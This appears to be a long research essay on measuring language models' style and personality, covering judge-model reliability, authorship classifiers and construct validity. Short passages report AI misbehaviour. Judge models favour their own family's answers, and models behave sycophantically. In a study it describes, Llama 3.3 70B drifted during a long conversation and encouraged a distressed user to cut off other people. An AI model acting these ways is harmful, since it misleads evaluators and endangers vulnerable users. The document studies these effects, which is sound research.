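Analysts can measure some traits without a reference by using software to count the words, emojis and bold phrases in each response. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) counted several kinds of formatting and found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet often used no bold text or headings, while GPT-4o and three other models used them more. This fits a later result based on a judge's labels, in which the next Claude model, 3.7 Sonnet, scored −0.42 against GPT-4o. Counting is easy and shows the size of a difference as well as its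 direction, so counts are worth reporting beside the strengths.

Politeness and warmth are harder to measure because there is nothing obvious to count. A judge could rate each response from 1 to 10, but it would again have to keep to one imagined scale. A yes-or-no question, such as whether the response compliments the user, is easier to apply consistently. Two equally flattering models might each get 80% yes answers, and two restrained models might each get 5%. The drawback is that a polite compliment and gushing praise would both count as yes.

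The analyst could also use several reference models. Comparing the ten models with GPT-4o on 500 prompts takes 5,000 comparisons, while comparing all 11 with one another takes 27,500. The analyst could then use the Bradley-Terry formula to place the models on one scale for each trait. No single model's quirks would determine the results, and the data would include a direct comparison between Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the scale would still be relative to the chosen group, so a habit that all 11 models share would not show up.

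Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, use a similar idea to identify which of eight models wrote a response. They average the embeddings of all eight models' responses to a prompt, then subtract this average from each response's embedding. This removes much of what the responses have in common from answering the same question. The subtraction raised their classifier's accuracy from 66% to 84%, which suggests that comparing a model with a group makes its manner easier to detect. However, the method requires every model's response to every prompt. Collecting these becomes expensive as the group grows, and impossible once a company withdraws a model whose responses weren't stored.

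Fixed anchor texts avoid that problem. For each prompt, researchers could write a plain answer, a slightly flattering one and a very flattering one, then compare every new model with all three. A model rated more flattering than the plain anchor but less than the slightly flattering one would fall between them on the scale, and two equally flattering models would both score high. But 500 prompts would need 1,500 texts for a single trait, and someone would have to check that each set differed only in flattery. The scale also could not separate two models that were both more flattering than the most flattering anchor, because both would score close to 1 against it.

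GPT-4o's stored responses already work as a simple set of anchors, with one text per prompt, and researchers can reuse them at no extra cost after OpenAI withdraws the model. For most purposes, keeping this fixed reference and adding counts or yes-or-no rates would address the worst problems. A full set of written anchors would make more sense for one or two traits that matter for safety, such as sycophancy.

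### Identifying a model from its text

Trait profiles start from named traits, but researchers can also distinguish models without choosing traits first, by training a classifier to identify which model wrote a response. Sun and colleagues collected 11,000 responses from each of five models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3). They trained the classifier on 10,000 responses from each model and tested it on the rest. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% expected from random guessing.

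They then altered the responses to find out which differences mattered, and trained a new classifier on each altered set.

| Text given to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original response | 97.1% |
| Chinese translation | 91.8% |
| Paraphrase | 91.4% |
| Words in random order, without punctuation or formatting | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, with all other text masked | 73.1% |
| One-paragraph summary | 58.1% |

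A classifier can identify the model in most cases from formatting alone, or from word choice alone. GPT-4o favoured "certainly" and "overall", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured "according to" and "based on". The classifier could also identify models from responses translated into Chinese. Few English phrases survive that translation, which suggests that the models also differ in what they include. However, a translation usually keeps the length of the original and the order of its points, so the classifier may have relied partly on those.

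High accuracy doesn't mean that the 40 curated traits capture what makes each model distinctive. In the VibeCheck experiments, discovered traits identified which of two models wrote a response about 80% of the time. Sun and colleagues' classifier scored at least 97% on every pair of their five models. The models and data differ, so the gap is only suggestive, but Modarres and colleagues found a similar pattern within a single study. Length, layout, punctuation and repetition identified the correct model out of eight 52% of the time, compared with 80% for word and character patterns. A classifier can use thousands of small wording habits that few people would call personality.

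Some of these habits may have arisen by accident. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey of this research, describes evidence that models trained on identical data can develop recognisable "natural fingerprints" because of randomness in training. Others come from the training data. Sun and colleagues trained two different base models, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, on the same conversations generated by ChatGPT. A classifier could then tell their responses apart only 59.8% of the time, compared with 96.5% when the models had different training. Guessing would give 50%. Developers who train on another company's outputs may therefore copy its model's habits without intending to.

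Related models are harder to tell apart. Sun and colleagues' classifier was 59.8% accurate at identifying which of four sizes of Qwen2.5 wrote a response, compared with 25% by chance. Modarres and colleagues tested pairs of Llama models and reached 61% to 72% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance. These results fit the idea that models in a family share a manner, but the trait profiles of ChatGPT show that a company can change that manner abruptly between versions.

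In their main test, Modarres and colleagues used newer models than Sun and colleagues, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and the public Llama 4 Maverick. Using all their kinds of evidence together, they identified the right one of eight models 81% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Accuracy fell to 56% after they had a language model paraphrase each response and then removed its first and last words, formatting, capital letters and punctuation. This figure isn't comparable to Sun and colleagues' 91% for paraphrases, because Modarres and colleagues had more models to choose from, only 799 prompts, a simpler classifier and a harsher transformation.

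Both classifiers assign every text to a model on a fixed list, even if the true author isn't on it. When Sun and colleagues left Grok-2 out of the training data, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok-2's responses to ChatGPT. That may be useful evidence that the two models write alike, but it would be a serious mistake in an investigation of who wrote a text.

Differences between models can persist across some changes of subject. *Who Wrote the Book?* (2026) computes a fingerprint for each book-length text from another language model's predictions at every word. These fingerprints group the books by the model that wrote them, whereas ordinary embeddings group them by genre. Changing the language has a larger effect. When Modarres and colleagues trained their combined classifier on English responses, it identified the right model for 35% of Persian responses and 39% of Chinese ones.

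How easily models can be told apart also depends on the task. Modarres and colleagues trained a classifier on three sets of prompts and tested it on a fourth, which contained five types of task. It was right for 95% of responses that gave arguments or advice and 88% of creative ones, but only 39% of those that combined information from sources and 36% of those that rewrote a text. A rewriting task fixes most of the content and often the style, so models have less room to differ. Someone who mainly uses a chatbot to edit their own drafts may notice much less difference between models than they would expect from a profile based on open-ended questions.

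## Whether a different judge would give the same profile

Almost every trait score so far depends on labels from one judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Researchers can check how reliable those labels are by rerunning the same judge, using a different judge, or collecting human labels. A judge can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two small open models graded each response three times. LLaMA-3-8B repeated its exact grade 97.3% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 92.3%, yet LLaMA's grades were further from those of human raters. On mathematics, the correlation between LLaMA's grades and the human ratings was only 0.03.

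### Asking the same judge again

*Reliability without Validity* (2026) measures how often judges repeat their verdicts on which of two responses is better. It uses Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.99 on the question set MT-Bench and 0.92 on JudgeBench, a harder set. Claude Haiku 4.5, the toolkit's second judge, scored 0.94 and 0.91.

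The judges did worse when the researchers swapped the order of the two responses. Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its verdict on 12% of MT-Bench pairs and 22% of JudgeBench pairs, and Haiku on 12% and 16%. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Haiku's verdict on pairs of summaries depended on their order in 908 cases. It picked whichever summary came second in 794 of those, and whichever came first in one. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports that position bias has almost disappeared from the 2026 judges it tested, but both of the toolkit's judges date from 2025.

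Because the toolkit shuffles the order of the responses, position bias acts like random error and slightly weakens the toolkit's scores. If a judge chooses by position in 12% of pairs, its labels for those pairs are effectively random, and kappa falls to 88% of its value without the bias. A strength of 0.39 would be measured as 0.34.

A judge may also guess when two responses hardly differ. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) finds that judges often name a winner even when their own average scores for the two responses are close. The toolkit's instructions also tell the judge to answer when it is unsure. Such guesses make a trait look more relevant than it is and lower its kappa. Strength should hardly change, since guesses add about as many matches as mismatches.

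All these figures concern overall quality, but repeatability can depend on what the judge is asked to rate. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), some judges were consistent when rating a summary's coherence but very inconsistent when rating its fluency. A Qwen 3 model gave the same judgement in all three runs for only 61.3% of MT-Bench cases, although *Reliability without Validity* reports an alpha of 0.99 for the 8B version of Qwen 3 on the same benchmark. Repeatability evidently depends on the procedure as well as the model.

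The evidence on repeatability is indirect for the toolkit's own traits. Findeis and colleagues ran their judge three times on a small sample, and its rate of agreement with people had a standard deviation of at most four percentage points on any trait. This is encouraging, but the rate can stay the same even if individual labels change.

### Checking the labels against people

The people in that sample were two of the paper's authors, who labelled 101 Arena comparisons for ten traits without seeing the judge's labels. For each trait, they decided whether it applied and, if so, which response showed it more. The ten traits were the five most encouraged and five most discouraged on Arena, according to an earlier version of the judge.

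The two authors agreed on whether a trait applied 82% of the time, on average. When both thought it applied, they chose the same response 88% of the time. The corresponding kappas were 0.34 and 0.60. The first kappa is low partly because some traits apply in nearly all pairs or hardly any, so two people will often agree by chance. On politeness, for example, they agreed on whether the trait applied 78% of the time, but the kappa was only 0.09.

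The researchers then combined the two sets of human labels and compared them with the judge's. If the two people chose opposite responses, the researchers counted the trait as not applying. The table covers six of the ten traits.

| Trait | Two people agree that it applies or not | Two people choose the same response | Judge agrees with people that it applies or not | Judge chooses the same response as people |
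|---|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 68% | 89% | 82% | 95% |
| More concise | 68% | 89% | 59% | 95% |
| More structured formatting | 73% | 92% | 81% | 89% |
| More confident statements | 79% | 67% | 67% | 84% |
| More polite | 78% | 100% | 74% | 87% |
| More factually correct | 90% | 90% | 82% | 64% |
| Mean of all ten traits | 82% | 88% | 80% | 88% |

The judge did about as well as a second person on length and structure. On confidence, its 84% agreement with the combined labels isn't directly comparable to the 67% agreement between the two people, because the combined labels leave out the pairs on which those people contradicted each other.

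The judge is weakest on factual correctness, where it chose the same response as the people only 64% of the time, when coin tosses would give 50%. This affects the finding that Arena voters favour correct answers, for which the measured kappa was 0.35. If the judge were wrong at random in 36% of pairs, the measured kappa would be only 28% of the true one. The true kappa would then have to be 1.25, which is impossible because kappa cannot exceed 1. The check may understate the judge's accuracy, perhaps because the two people made mistakes or because the figure probably rests on 30 pairs or fewer. Alternatively, the judge's errors may lean towards responses that voters liked for other reasons, such as their length or structure.

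The paper also reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash agrees with people 95% of the time when it votes several times per label and a trait counts only if the votes are unanimous. The published profiles use a single vote, which gives 88% agreement. Requiring unanimity also removes pairs on which the judge is inconsistent. These are probably harder, so some of the improvement comes from judging easier pairs. Findeis and colleagues kept the single vote because several votes would have tripled the cost. With several votes, GPT-5-mini reached 96% on factual correctness, against 78% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it cost more to run.

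Nobody checked the other 30 traits against people. They include creativity, humour and casual language, on which the two judges later disagreed badly.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) reports a much larger comparison with people. In it, 151 paid raters and three judge models rated responses from 25 models on five broad qualities. After averaging the ratings for each model, Contreras found that the people's and judges' ratings correlated at 0.51 on average, from 0.25 for deference to 0.63 for guardedness (how cautious a model is).

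The judges' verbosity ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for the people's ratings. Part of this gap must be noise in the human ratings, since the median model had just 37. But people may also find an answer wordy because of its preambles and disclaimers, and a judge that rates by length would miss this.

### When length affects other labels

A judge's preference for long answers could also distort labels for traits unrelated to length. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tests this by adding an authoritative-sounding but empty clause to some statements, so that length is no longer correlated with quality. Judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemini and DeepSeek families, along with GPT-4o-mini, tended to favour the longer statements. They did not favour obvious filler, so they were responding to apparent substance.

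Judges differ in their preference for answer length. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), some judges, including a Llama model, preferred expanded answers, while a Claude model slightly preferred the shorter ones and GPT-4o was close to neutral. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, all five of the 2026 judges had a verbosity bias when choosing the better response.

A judge asked which response is more verbose is unlikely to make this error, because length is the right thing to look at. The error is more likely when the judge is asked about correctness or confidence, since an elaborate answer can seem both correct and confident. Scores for those traits therefore need more human checking than scores for formatting or length.

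### Replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash with Claude Haiku 4.5

Findeis and colleagues had Haiku relabel the 4,971 comparisons between ten models and GPT-4o on 40 traits each. For each trait, they ranked the ten models under both judges and calculated Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. The median across traits was 0.83. Resampling the data under one judge gave 0.927, which is a more realistic ceiling than 1 because rankings also vary with the sample of prompts. When both judges gave a statistically significant score, their signs matched 95.5% of the time.

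Those summaries suggest that most of the profile would be similar with a different judge, but a median can hide traits for which the ranking of the models is not preserved at all. In the table, "Flash" is Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the rank correlations are calculated from the published scores for all ten models.

| Trait | GPT-5.1-Chat (Flash) | GPT-5.1-Chat (Haiku) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Flash) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Haiku) | Rank correlation |
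|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | −0.85 | −0.85 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| More creative and original | −0.05 | −0.10 | 0.34 | 0.73 | 0.9 |
| More polite | −0.28 | −0.51 | 0.47 | −0.22 | 0.8 |
| More casual language | 0.03 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.4 |
| More confident statements | −0.12 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.07 | −0.1 |

With Haiku as the judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro's politeness score fell from 0.47 to −0.22, but the order of the models changed much less. Haiku rated all ten models less polite than GPT-4o, and Gemini 2.5 Pro moved only from first to third among the ten. Describing it as "politer than most of these models" is therefore safer than describing it as "politer than GPT-4o".

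For confidence, even the order is unreliable. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, GPT-5.1-Chat is the least confident of the ten models. With Haiku as the judge, it is the most confident, and Gemini 2.5 Pro drops from first to ninth. The two people in the human check had trouble with this trait too. Until someone collects more human labels, a claim that one of these models sounds more confident than another depends as much on the judge as on the models.

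The swap covered only comparisons between models, so it can't show how much the results on which traits voters favour depend on the judge. The comparison of three toolkits, for which GPT-4o-mini labelled 1,000 MultiPref pairs, gives a hint. With those labels, the strength of experts' preference was 0.21 for confident statements and 0.20 for factual correctness. With Gemini 2.5 Flash's labels for the full dataset, which combines experts and non-experts, the strengths were only 0.06 and 0.07. Although the samples differ, the judge probably accounts for much of the difference, because the confidence intervals are far apart and experts and non-experts had fairly similar preferences on the traits published separately for them.

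### Opposite traits as a consistency check

Researchers can find some of a judge's errors without a second judge or human labels by asking it about opposite traits. If one response is more verbose, the other should be more concise. Both traits should therefore distinguish the responses in the same pairs, and a model's scores on them should be equal and opposite.

Gemini 2.5 Flash gets the direction right, but on Arena it finds a more verbose response about twice as often as a more concise one (96% versus 47% of pairs). The gap is smaller on MultiPref (96% versus 66%) and smallest on PRISM (94% versus 79%), which has a 50-word limit.

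A likely reason is that the judge only calls responses concise if they are short in absolute terms. The shorter of two long essays is less verbose than the other, but few people would call it concise. The scores for individual models fit this explanation. GPT-5.1-Chat gives very short answers, and its scores are nearly equal and opposite, at −0.85 for verbosity and 0.79 for concision. Gemini 3.1 Pro writes at length, so the shorter response is usually GPT-4o's, which may not be especially short. Gemini's scores are 0.59 and −0.27. With Haiku as the judge, they are 0.54 and −0.60, as if the two traits were opposites.

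The people in the human check seem to have read the words as Haiku does, because they agreed with each other equally often about verbosity and concision. Gemini 2.5 Flash's judgments of whether a trait applied matched theirs 82% of the time for verbosity but 59% for concision.

GPT-5.1-Chat's score for casual language changed so much between judges because Gemini 2.5 Flash rarely rated it more casual than GPT-4o, though both judges rated it less formal. Gemini 2.5 Flash scores it at −0.39 for formal language and 0.03 for casual language, while Haiku gives −0.67 and 0.63. Haiku's scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro are less symmetrical, at −0.26 for formal language and 0.00 for casual. This asymmetry need not be an error, since plain prose can be neither formal nor casual.

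One remedy is to replace each such pair with a single question that describes both ends, as VibeCheck does with its axes. A judge could still pass the check while misreading a trait if it misread the opposite trait in the same way, so passing is weaker evidence than agreement with people.

### Whether judges favour their own family

Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled responses from three Gemini models, so it may have favoured them. Judge models often favour their own answers. In *UDA* (2025), judges rated their own answers to a set of difficult prompts anywhere from 38% below to 90% above other judges' ratings of the same answers.

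*Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out that such figures can mix bias with quality, because a judge that writes the best answers ought to rank them highly. To separate the two, it compares the judge's scores with trusted judgements of the same answers. *Play Favorites* (2025) controls for quality statistically and finds that the GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still favoured their own answers, while Llama 3 8B was biased against its own. Claude and GPT judges also tended to favour other models in their families. *CAREBench* (2026) finds that newer judges from the Claude, Gemini and GPT families had a modest tendency to be lenient towards models in their own family when judging whether responses were acceptable for child safety.

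Hiding the models' names does little to stop judges favouring their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answer more favourably than outside judges did, and hiding the names removed only about 8% of the bias. Judges may simply favour familiar text, so *Who Judges Matters* (2026) records the probability each judge assigns to the words of every response.

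These studies mostly concern judgments of quality. A judge that favors a related model's answer can still report correctly that the answer contains more bold text, so the bias could be smaller for trait labels.

Findeis and colleagues tested for it with a method called difference in differences. For each model and trait, they subtracted Haiku's strength score from Gemini 2.5 Flash's. They then compared the average gap for a family with the average gap for the GPT models, which are related to neither judge:

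$$\text{contrast}_F = \overline{(S_{\text{Flash}} - S_{\text{Haiku}})}_F - \overline{(S_{\text{Flash}} - S_{\text{Haiku}})}_{\text{GPT}}$$

On politeness, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the GPT models 0.30 higher than Haiku did, on average. If it were simply more likely to call any of these models polite, the gap would be about 0.30 for every family. The gap was 0.40 for the Gemini models and 0.12 for the Claude models, so the contrasts with the GPT gap are 0.10 and −0.18. Favouritism would produce this pattern, with each judge scoring models from its own family higher than the GPT gap predicts. An OpenAI judge's scores would have been harder to interpret, since the judge would be related to the reference model, GPT-4o, in every comparison.

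Ignoring signs, the contrasts average 0.11 for Gemini and 0.07 for Claude across the 40 traits, and 17 of the Gemini contrasts and 13 of the Claude ones are statistically significant. The signed averages are close to zero, at 0.025 for Gemini and −0.016 for Claude, because large positive and negative values cancel out.

Even a significant contrast can't establish favouritism, because two judges may interpret a trait differently in a way that happens to match a family's style. This probably explains the largest contrast, 0.54 for Gemini on "provides conclusions without full reasoning". All ten of Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores on this trait are within 0.05 of zero, while Haiku's range from −0.46 for the long answers of Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.58 for the short ones of GPT-5.1-Chat. Haiku tied the trait to something like brevity, which is enough to explain the contrast without Gemini 2.5 Flash favouring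 Gemini models.

Several other large contrasts are the opposite of what we would expect if the judge favoured related models. Relative to the baseline, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the Gemini models higher scores for an avoidant tone and lower scores for providing examples and engaging with the user. Different interpretations of the traits therefore seem to explain most of the large contrasts better than favouritism does, although some favouritism could also contribute. Findeis and colleagues likewise treat self-preference as only a possible cause.

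For some traits, researchers could check the judges by counting. The largest Claude contrast is for bold and italic text (−0.25). Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for instance, scores −0.42 with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge and −0.18 with Haiku. Counting the formatted phrases would show which judge was closer. For politeness, people would have to label a sample of responses from each family without knowing which model wrote them. Without such checks, a difference of about 0.1 between two families on a single trait could easily come from the judge.

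### What a trustworthy profile would state

A published profile should give the judge's exact version and full instructions, including the wording of each trait and the rules for ties. These details can matter as much as the choice of model, since Feedback Forensics and VibeCheck got very different verbosity scores from the same judge.

The profile should also state how many votes went into each label, how the software combined them, and what it did with answers it could not read. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) counts such records as part of a judge's reliability, along with accuracy, resistance to bias and whether the judge's errors are independent of other judges' errors.

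A second judge from another model family is worth adding, and the profile should include both sets of scores. Averaging them can hide disagreement between the judges. For example, the average of 0.47 and −0.22 is about 0.13, which would make Gemini 2.5 Pro look slightly more polite than GPT-4o, although neither judge found that.

Agreement between judges does not prove that they are right because, as Contreras points out, comparing them cannot reveal a bias they all share. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* finds that the prompt accounts for about 40% of the variation in whether a superficial change flips a verdict, so many judges tend to fail on the same prompts.

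The human check should therefore cover every trait on which the profile makes a claim, and the report should state who the people were and how many pairs they labelled. If the judge's true agreement with people is around 90%, estimating it to within five percentage points takes about 140 pairs in which the trait applies. Refusal applies in only 7% of Arena pairs, so getting 140 from a random sample would mean labelling about 2,000. People could label fewer pairs if they were given ones in which the judge has found the trait, plus a random sample of the others to estimate how often the judge misses the trait.

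## What it means to call a response profile a personality

If two judge models and a panel of people all agree that one model's responses are friendlier than another's, that establishes a fact about those two sets of responses. Calling the first model friendly usually implies more, including that it will be friendly in other situations. How much evidence is needed to call a response profile a personality depends on how the writer defines "personality".

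### Four definitions and three hard cases

Findeis and colleagues use a very broad definition of personality, which covers any distinctive characteristic that isn't a capability. Taken literally, this definition would count a model's unusually frequent use of the letter "e" as a personality trait.

Dunlap and colleagues use the same letter, "e", as an example of what they want to leave out. In VibeCheck, a useful "vibe" must separate the models, be perceptible to people, and help predict which response people prefer. Frequent use of "e" might separate two models, but voters are unlikely to care about it.

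In *Character training*, a 2025 essay on Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert treats character as the manner of a response, not its content. He has since widened this to include a model's values, in *Crafting Model Character and Products*, a chapter of his textbook updated in 2026. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues likewise write in *Open Character Training* (2025) that an AI assistant's character influences both its surface behaviour and its apparent values, beliefs and ethics.

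Psychologists usually mean more by "personality" than a response profile. Serapio-García and colleagues, who gave personality tests to language models, follow the psychological literature in defining it as an entity's "characteristic patterns of thought, feeling, and behavior". A trait profile contains no direct evidence about thought or feeling, so it can support at most a claim about behaviour.

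The definitions overlap on many ordinary cases, such as a cheerful tone, but differ on emojis, refusals and factual correctness, which are all on the toolkit's list of 40 traits.

| Definition | Emoji use | Refusals | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinctive, and not a capability | Counts | Count, unless the model is unable to answer | Doesn't count |
| Manner, not content | Counts | Only the way the model refuses | Doesn't count |
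| A difference between two texts that people perceive | Counts | Count | Counts if readers notice the error |
| Characteristic patterns of thought, feeling and behaviour | Only as part of a wider pattern | Count if they reflect a general tendency, such as caution | Doesn't count, though carelessness would |

Refusals show how hard it is to separate manner from content. Lambert's chapter compares versions of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, trained on different personalities. When asked where to buy steroids, every version refuses in its own style. If only manner matters, these versions differ in personality, but a model that politely refuses has the same personality as one that politely gives an address. Most people would find that odd, which may be one reason to include values in the definition.

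A model can give a factually wrong answer because it lacks the knowledge or because it goes along with a mistaken user. The second kind of error is much closer to what people mean by character, so factual correctness can reflect character as well as capability. A judge that sees only the two responses can't tell which kind of error it is looking at.

### Construct validity

Psychologists have faced a similar problem in testing for anxiety or intelligence, because they cannot observe either one directly. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) calls such an attribute a construct. A test has construct validity to the extent that it measures the construct its users say it measures.

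They give the example of a test that correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed a psychology exam. If a researcher claims only that the test predicts sweating, the correlation is all the evidence needed. If the researcher claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, other explanations matter too. For example, the test might measure academic ambition, and ambitious students might sweat more when they fail.

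More evidence can help decide between these. In the example, the test also correlates at 0.45 with ratings of tenseness by the students' fraternity brothers, and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. It has almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which is evidence against ambition. Cronbach and Meehl call the web of laws that connects a construct to other constructs and to observations a nomological network. A test's name is justified when its results match what this network predicts, including where it predicts no correlation.

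Some trait scores need almost none of this. Anyone can check "Uses more bold and italic text" by counting. "Has a friendlier tone" needs a little more, because people must agree on what sounds friendly. "Is a warm model" needs a network, because it implies things about how the model will treat people in conversations that nobody has sampled.

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposed a way to check part of a nomological network. *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Trochim) describes it as partly an attempt to provide a practical method, which the nomological network had lacked. The researcher measures at least two traits by at least two methods and correlates all the scores. Scores for the same trait should agree across methods (convergent validity), and should agree more closely than scores for different traits do (discriminant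 validity).

The following invented correlations are for a group of models scored on confidence and verbosity, once by a judge model and once by human raters.

| | Confidence (judge) | Verbosity (judge) | Confidence (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity (judge) | 0.70 | | |
| Confidence (people) | 0.30 | 0.20 | |
| Verbosity (people) | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

The judge's verbosity scores closely match people's, with a correlation of 0.85, but its confidence scores match poorly, with a correlation of only 0.30. Its confidence scores correlate more strongly with people's verbosity scores, at 0.60, so the judge is probably treating long answers as confident ones. The judge's own confidence and verbosity scores share about half of their variance (r² = 0.49).

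The methods need to be as independent as possible for this to work, so a judge and a panel of people make a better pair than two judges.

Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice to test a nomological network quantitatively, and that the construct validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown. If he is right, it would be unfair to hold AI researchers to a stricter standard than most psychologists meet.

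### Whether traits hold across situations

Psychologists have also disagreed about whether people have the stable traits that personality tests are meant to measure. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel argued that trait scores only weakly predict what people do in particular situations. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han et al., 2026) cites his book for the estimate that correlations between broad traits and specific behaviours rarely exceed about 0.20. A correlation of 0.20 accounts for 4% of the variation in behaviour.

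Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that a single act is a poor sample of how a person behaves. Averages over many occasions, he argued, show stable differences between people even when single acts hardly correlate. A standard formula in psychological testing, the Spearman-Brown formula, shows why. If behaviour on any two occasions correlates at *r* across people, the correlation between two averages, each over *k* occasions, is

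$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k - 1)\,r}$$

With *r* = 0.20, averages over 10 occasions correlate at 2/2.8, or 0.71. Averages over 500 occasions correlate at 0.99.

The same arithmetic applies to trait profiles. The toolkit compares models on about 500 prompts, so a model's average could be very stable even if its manner varied a lot from one prompt to the next. But a stable average is still a poor guide to any single response, which is what a user receives. The formula also assumes that all the occasions come from the same pool. A model's average over 500 Arena prompts should closely match its average over 500 other Arena prompts, but the formula doesn't guarantee that it will match the average over PRISM's conversations about values.

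Mischel and Yuichi Shoda later proposed a view compatible with both findings, in which people have stable patterns of variation, such as being talkative with friends and quiet with strangers. A model that is reliably confident on some topics and hesitant on others would have such a pattern, and scoring each topic separately would reveal it.

### From a profile to a personality

The case for saying that a profile describes a personality, in a sense stronger than style, can be set out as four premises:

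1. The differences between models' responses are regular.
2. They persist when the prompts, the system prompt or the length of the conversation changes.
3. They belong to the model, not to a role that someone has told it to play.
4. They predict behaviour outside the sample used to measure them.

A trait could satisfy some of these and fail others, so it makes little sense to ask whether a whole profile passes.

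Regularity is the easiest premise to support. Many trait scores are far from zero with narrow intervals, and Sun and colleagues' classifier nearly always identified which of five models wrote a response.

One objection is that something can behave regularly without having a personality, as a printer does when it smudges the same corner of every page. Separate habits start to look more like a trait when they occur together in a way that the trait would explain. Cronbach and Meehl make a similar point about dominance. If it is a general tendency, test items about different dominant behaviours should correlate with one another, even if only weakly.

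In the published scores, friendliness, enthusiasm and compliments all fell sharply between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, which suggests that a single trait like warmth may have changed. But the same judge supplied all three labels, so its label for one trait may have influenced the others. A better test would use human ratings, with different people rating each trait.

The regularities also belong to a particular version of a model. ChatGPT's manner changed so abruptly between versions that the phrase "ChatGPT's personality" can mislead without a version number.

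### Persistence across conversations

Kocielnik and colleagues tested whether models' behaviour stays the same when the preceding conversation changes. They gave 11 models four tasks under 54 conditions each, which varied settings such as the randomness of the output and the system prompt (the developer's instructions, given before the user writes anything). In one version, a model answered questions about a policy for the task, such as playing a game cautiously, and then did the task in the same conversation. In the other, it did the task in a new conversation. They then correlated each model's behaviour across the matching conditions.

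| Behaviour | Task | Correlation between the two versions |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit bias | Word associations in six areas | 0.98 |
| Honesty | Stating confidence in two stages | 0.45 |
| Risk-taking | A card game | 0.41 |
| Sycophancy | A test based on Solomon Asch's conformity experiments | −0.02 |

What came before hardly affected implicit bias but strongly affected sycophancy. Some models tended to be least sycophantic in one version in the settings where they had been most sycophantic in the other, with correlations of −0.96 for Qwen 235B and −0.90 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that earlier questions prime sycophancy, and that language models' dispositions need not carry over from one context to another.

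These correlations show that a researcher can't assume that a sycophancy score from one kind of conversation applies to another. They do not show that average sycophancy is unstable, or that the ranking of the models would change, because they compare conditions within one model. If a model gave in to the user at the same rate in every condition, its behaviour would be perfectly stable, but there would be no variation to correlate.

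Long conversations can change a model's manner without any instruction to do so. Lambert describes a study by Lu and colleagues that recorded the internal activity of models while they played more than 275 characters, from engineer to trickster. The researchers then calculated the direction that separates the model's default assistant from the average of the other characters:

$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{axis}} = \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{assistant}} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{roles}}$$

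Each **h** is a list of numbers that represents the model's average internal activity. The researchers could track the model through a conversation by measuring how far its activity lay along this "Assistant Axis" at each turn. When a simulated user in emotional distress talked to Llama 3.3 70B, the model's activity moved steadily away from the assistant end. By turn 16, the model was encouraging the user to give up contact with other people.

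Lu and colleagues limited this drift. Whenever the activity along the axis fell below a threshold, they added just enough of the assistant direction to bring it back to that level. This substantially reduced harmful responses, with little loss of capability.

People behave differently after an hour with someone in distress, so similar drift in a model doesn't necessarily mean it lacks a personality. How far a model drifts could itself be a stable trait that differs between models. A profile based on ordinary prompts doesn't measure this, so researchers would have to run the same long conversations with each model and score the later turns separately.

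The same approach would work for system prompts. If ten models all became more formal when told to be professional but still ranked in the same order, their differences in formality would have persisted in the sense that matters for comparison. The published profiles are based on one set of prompts for the ten models and do not test this.

### The model and the roles it plays

When a chatbot writes like a pirate on request, people don't usually conclude that the model has a pirate's personality. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) distinguishes such role-play from persona training. In role-play, a model takes on the identity of a particular person or an explicit role, such as a tutor. Persona training changes how the model communicates while it continues to present itself as an AI assistant.

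The distinction has some practical support. Lambert reports that in work he co-authored with Maiya and others, traits instilled by training were more robust than traits instilled by a prompt. Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so a trained trait is present before anyone types an instruction.

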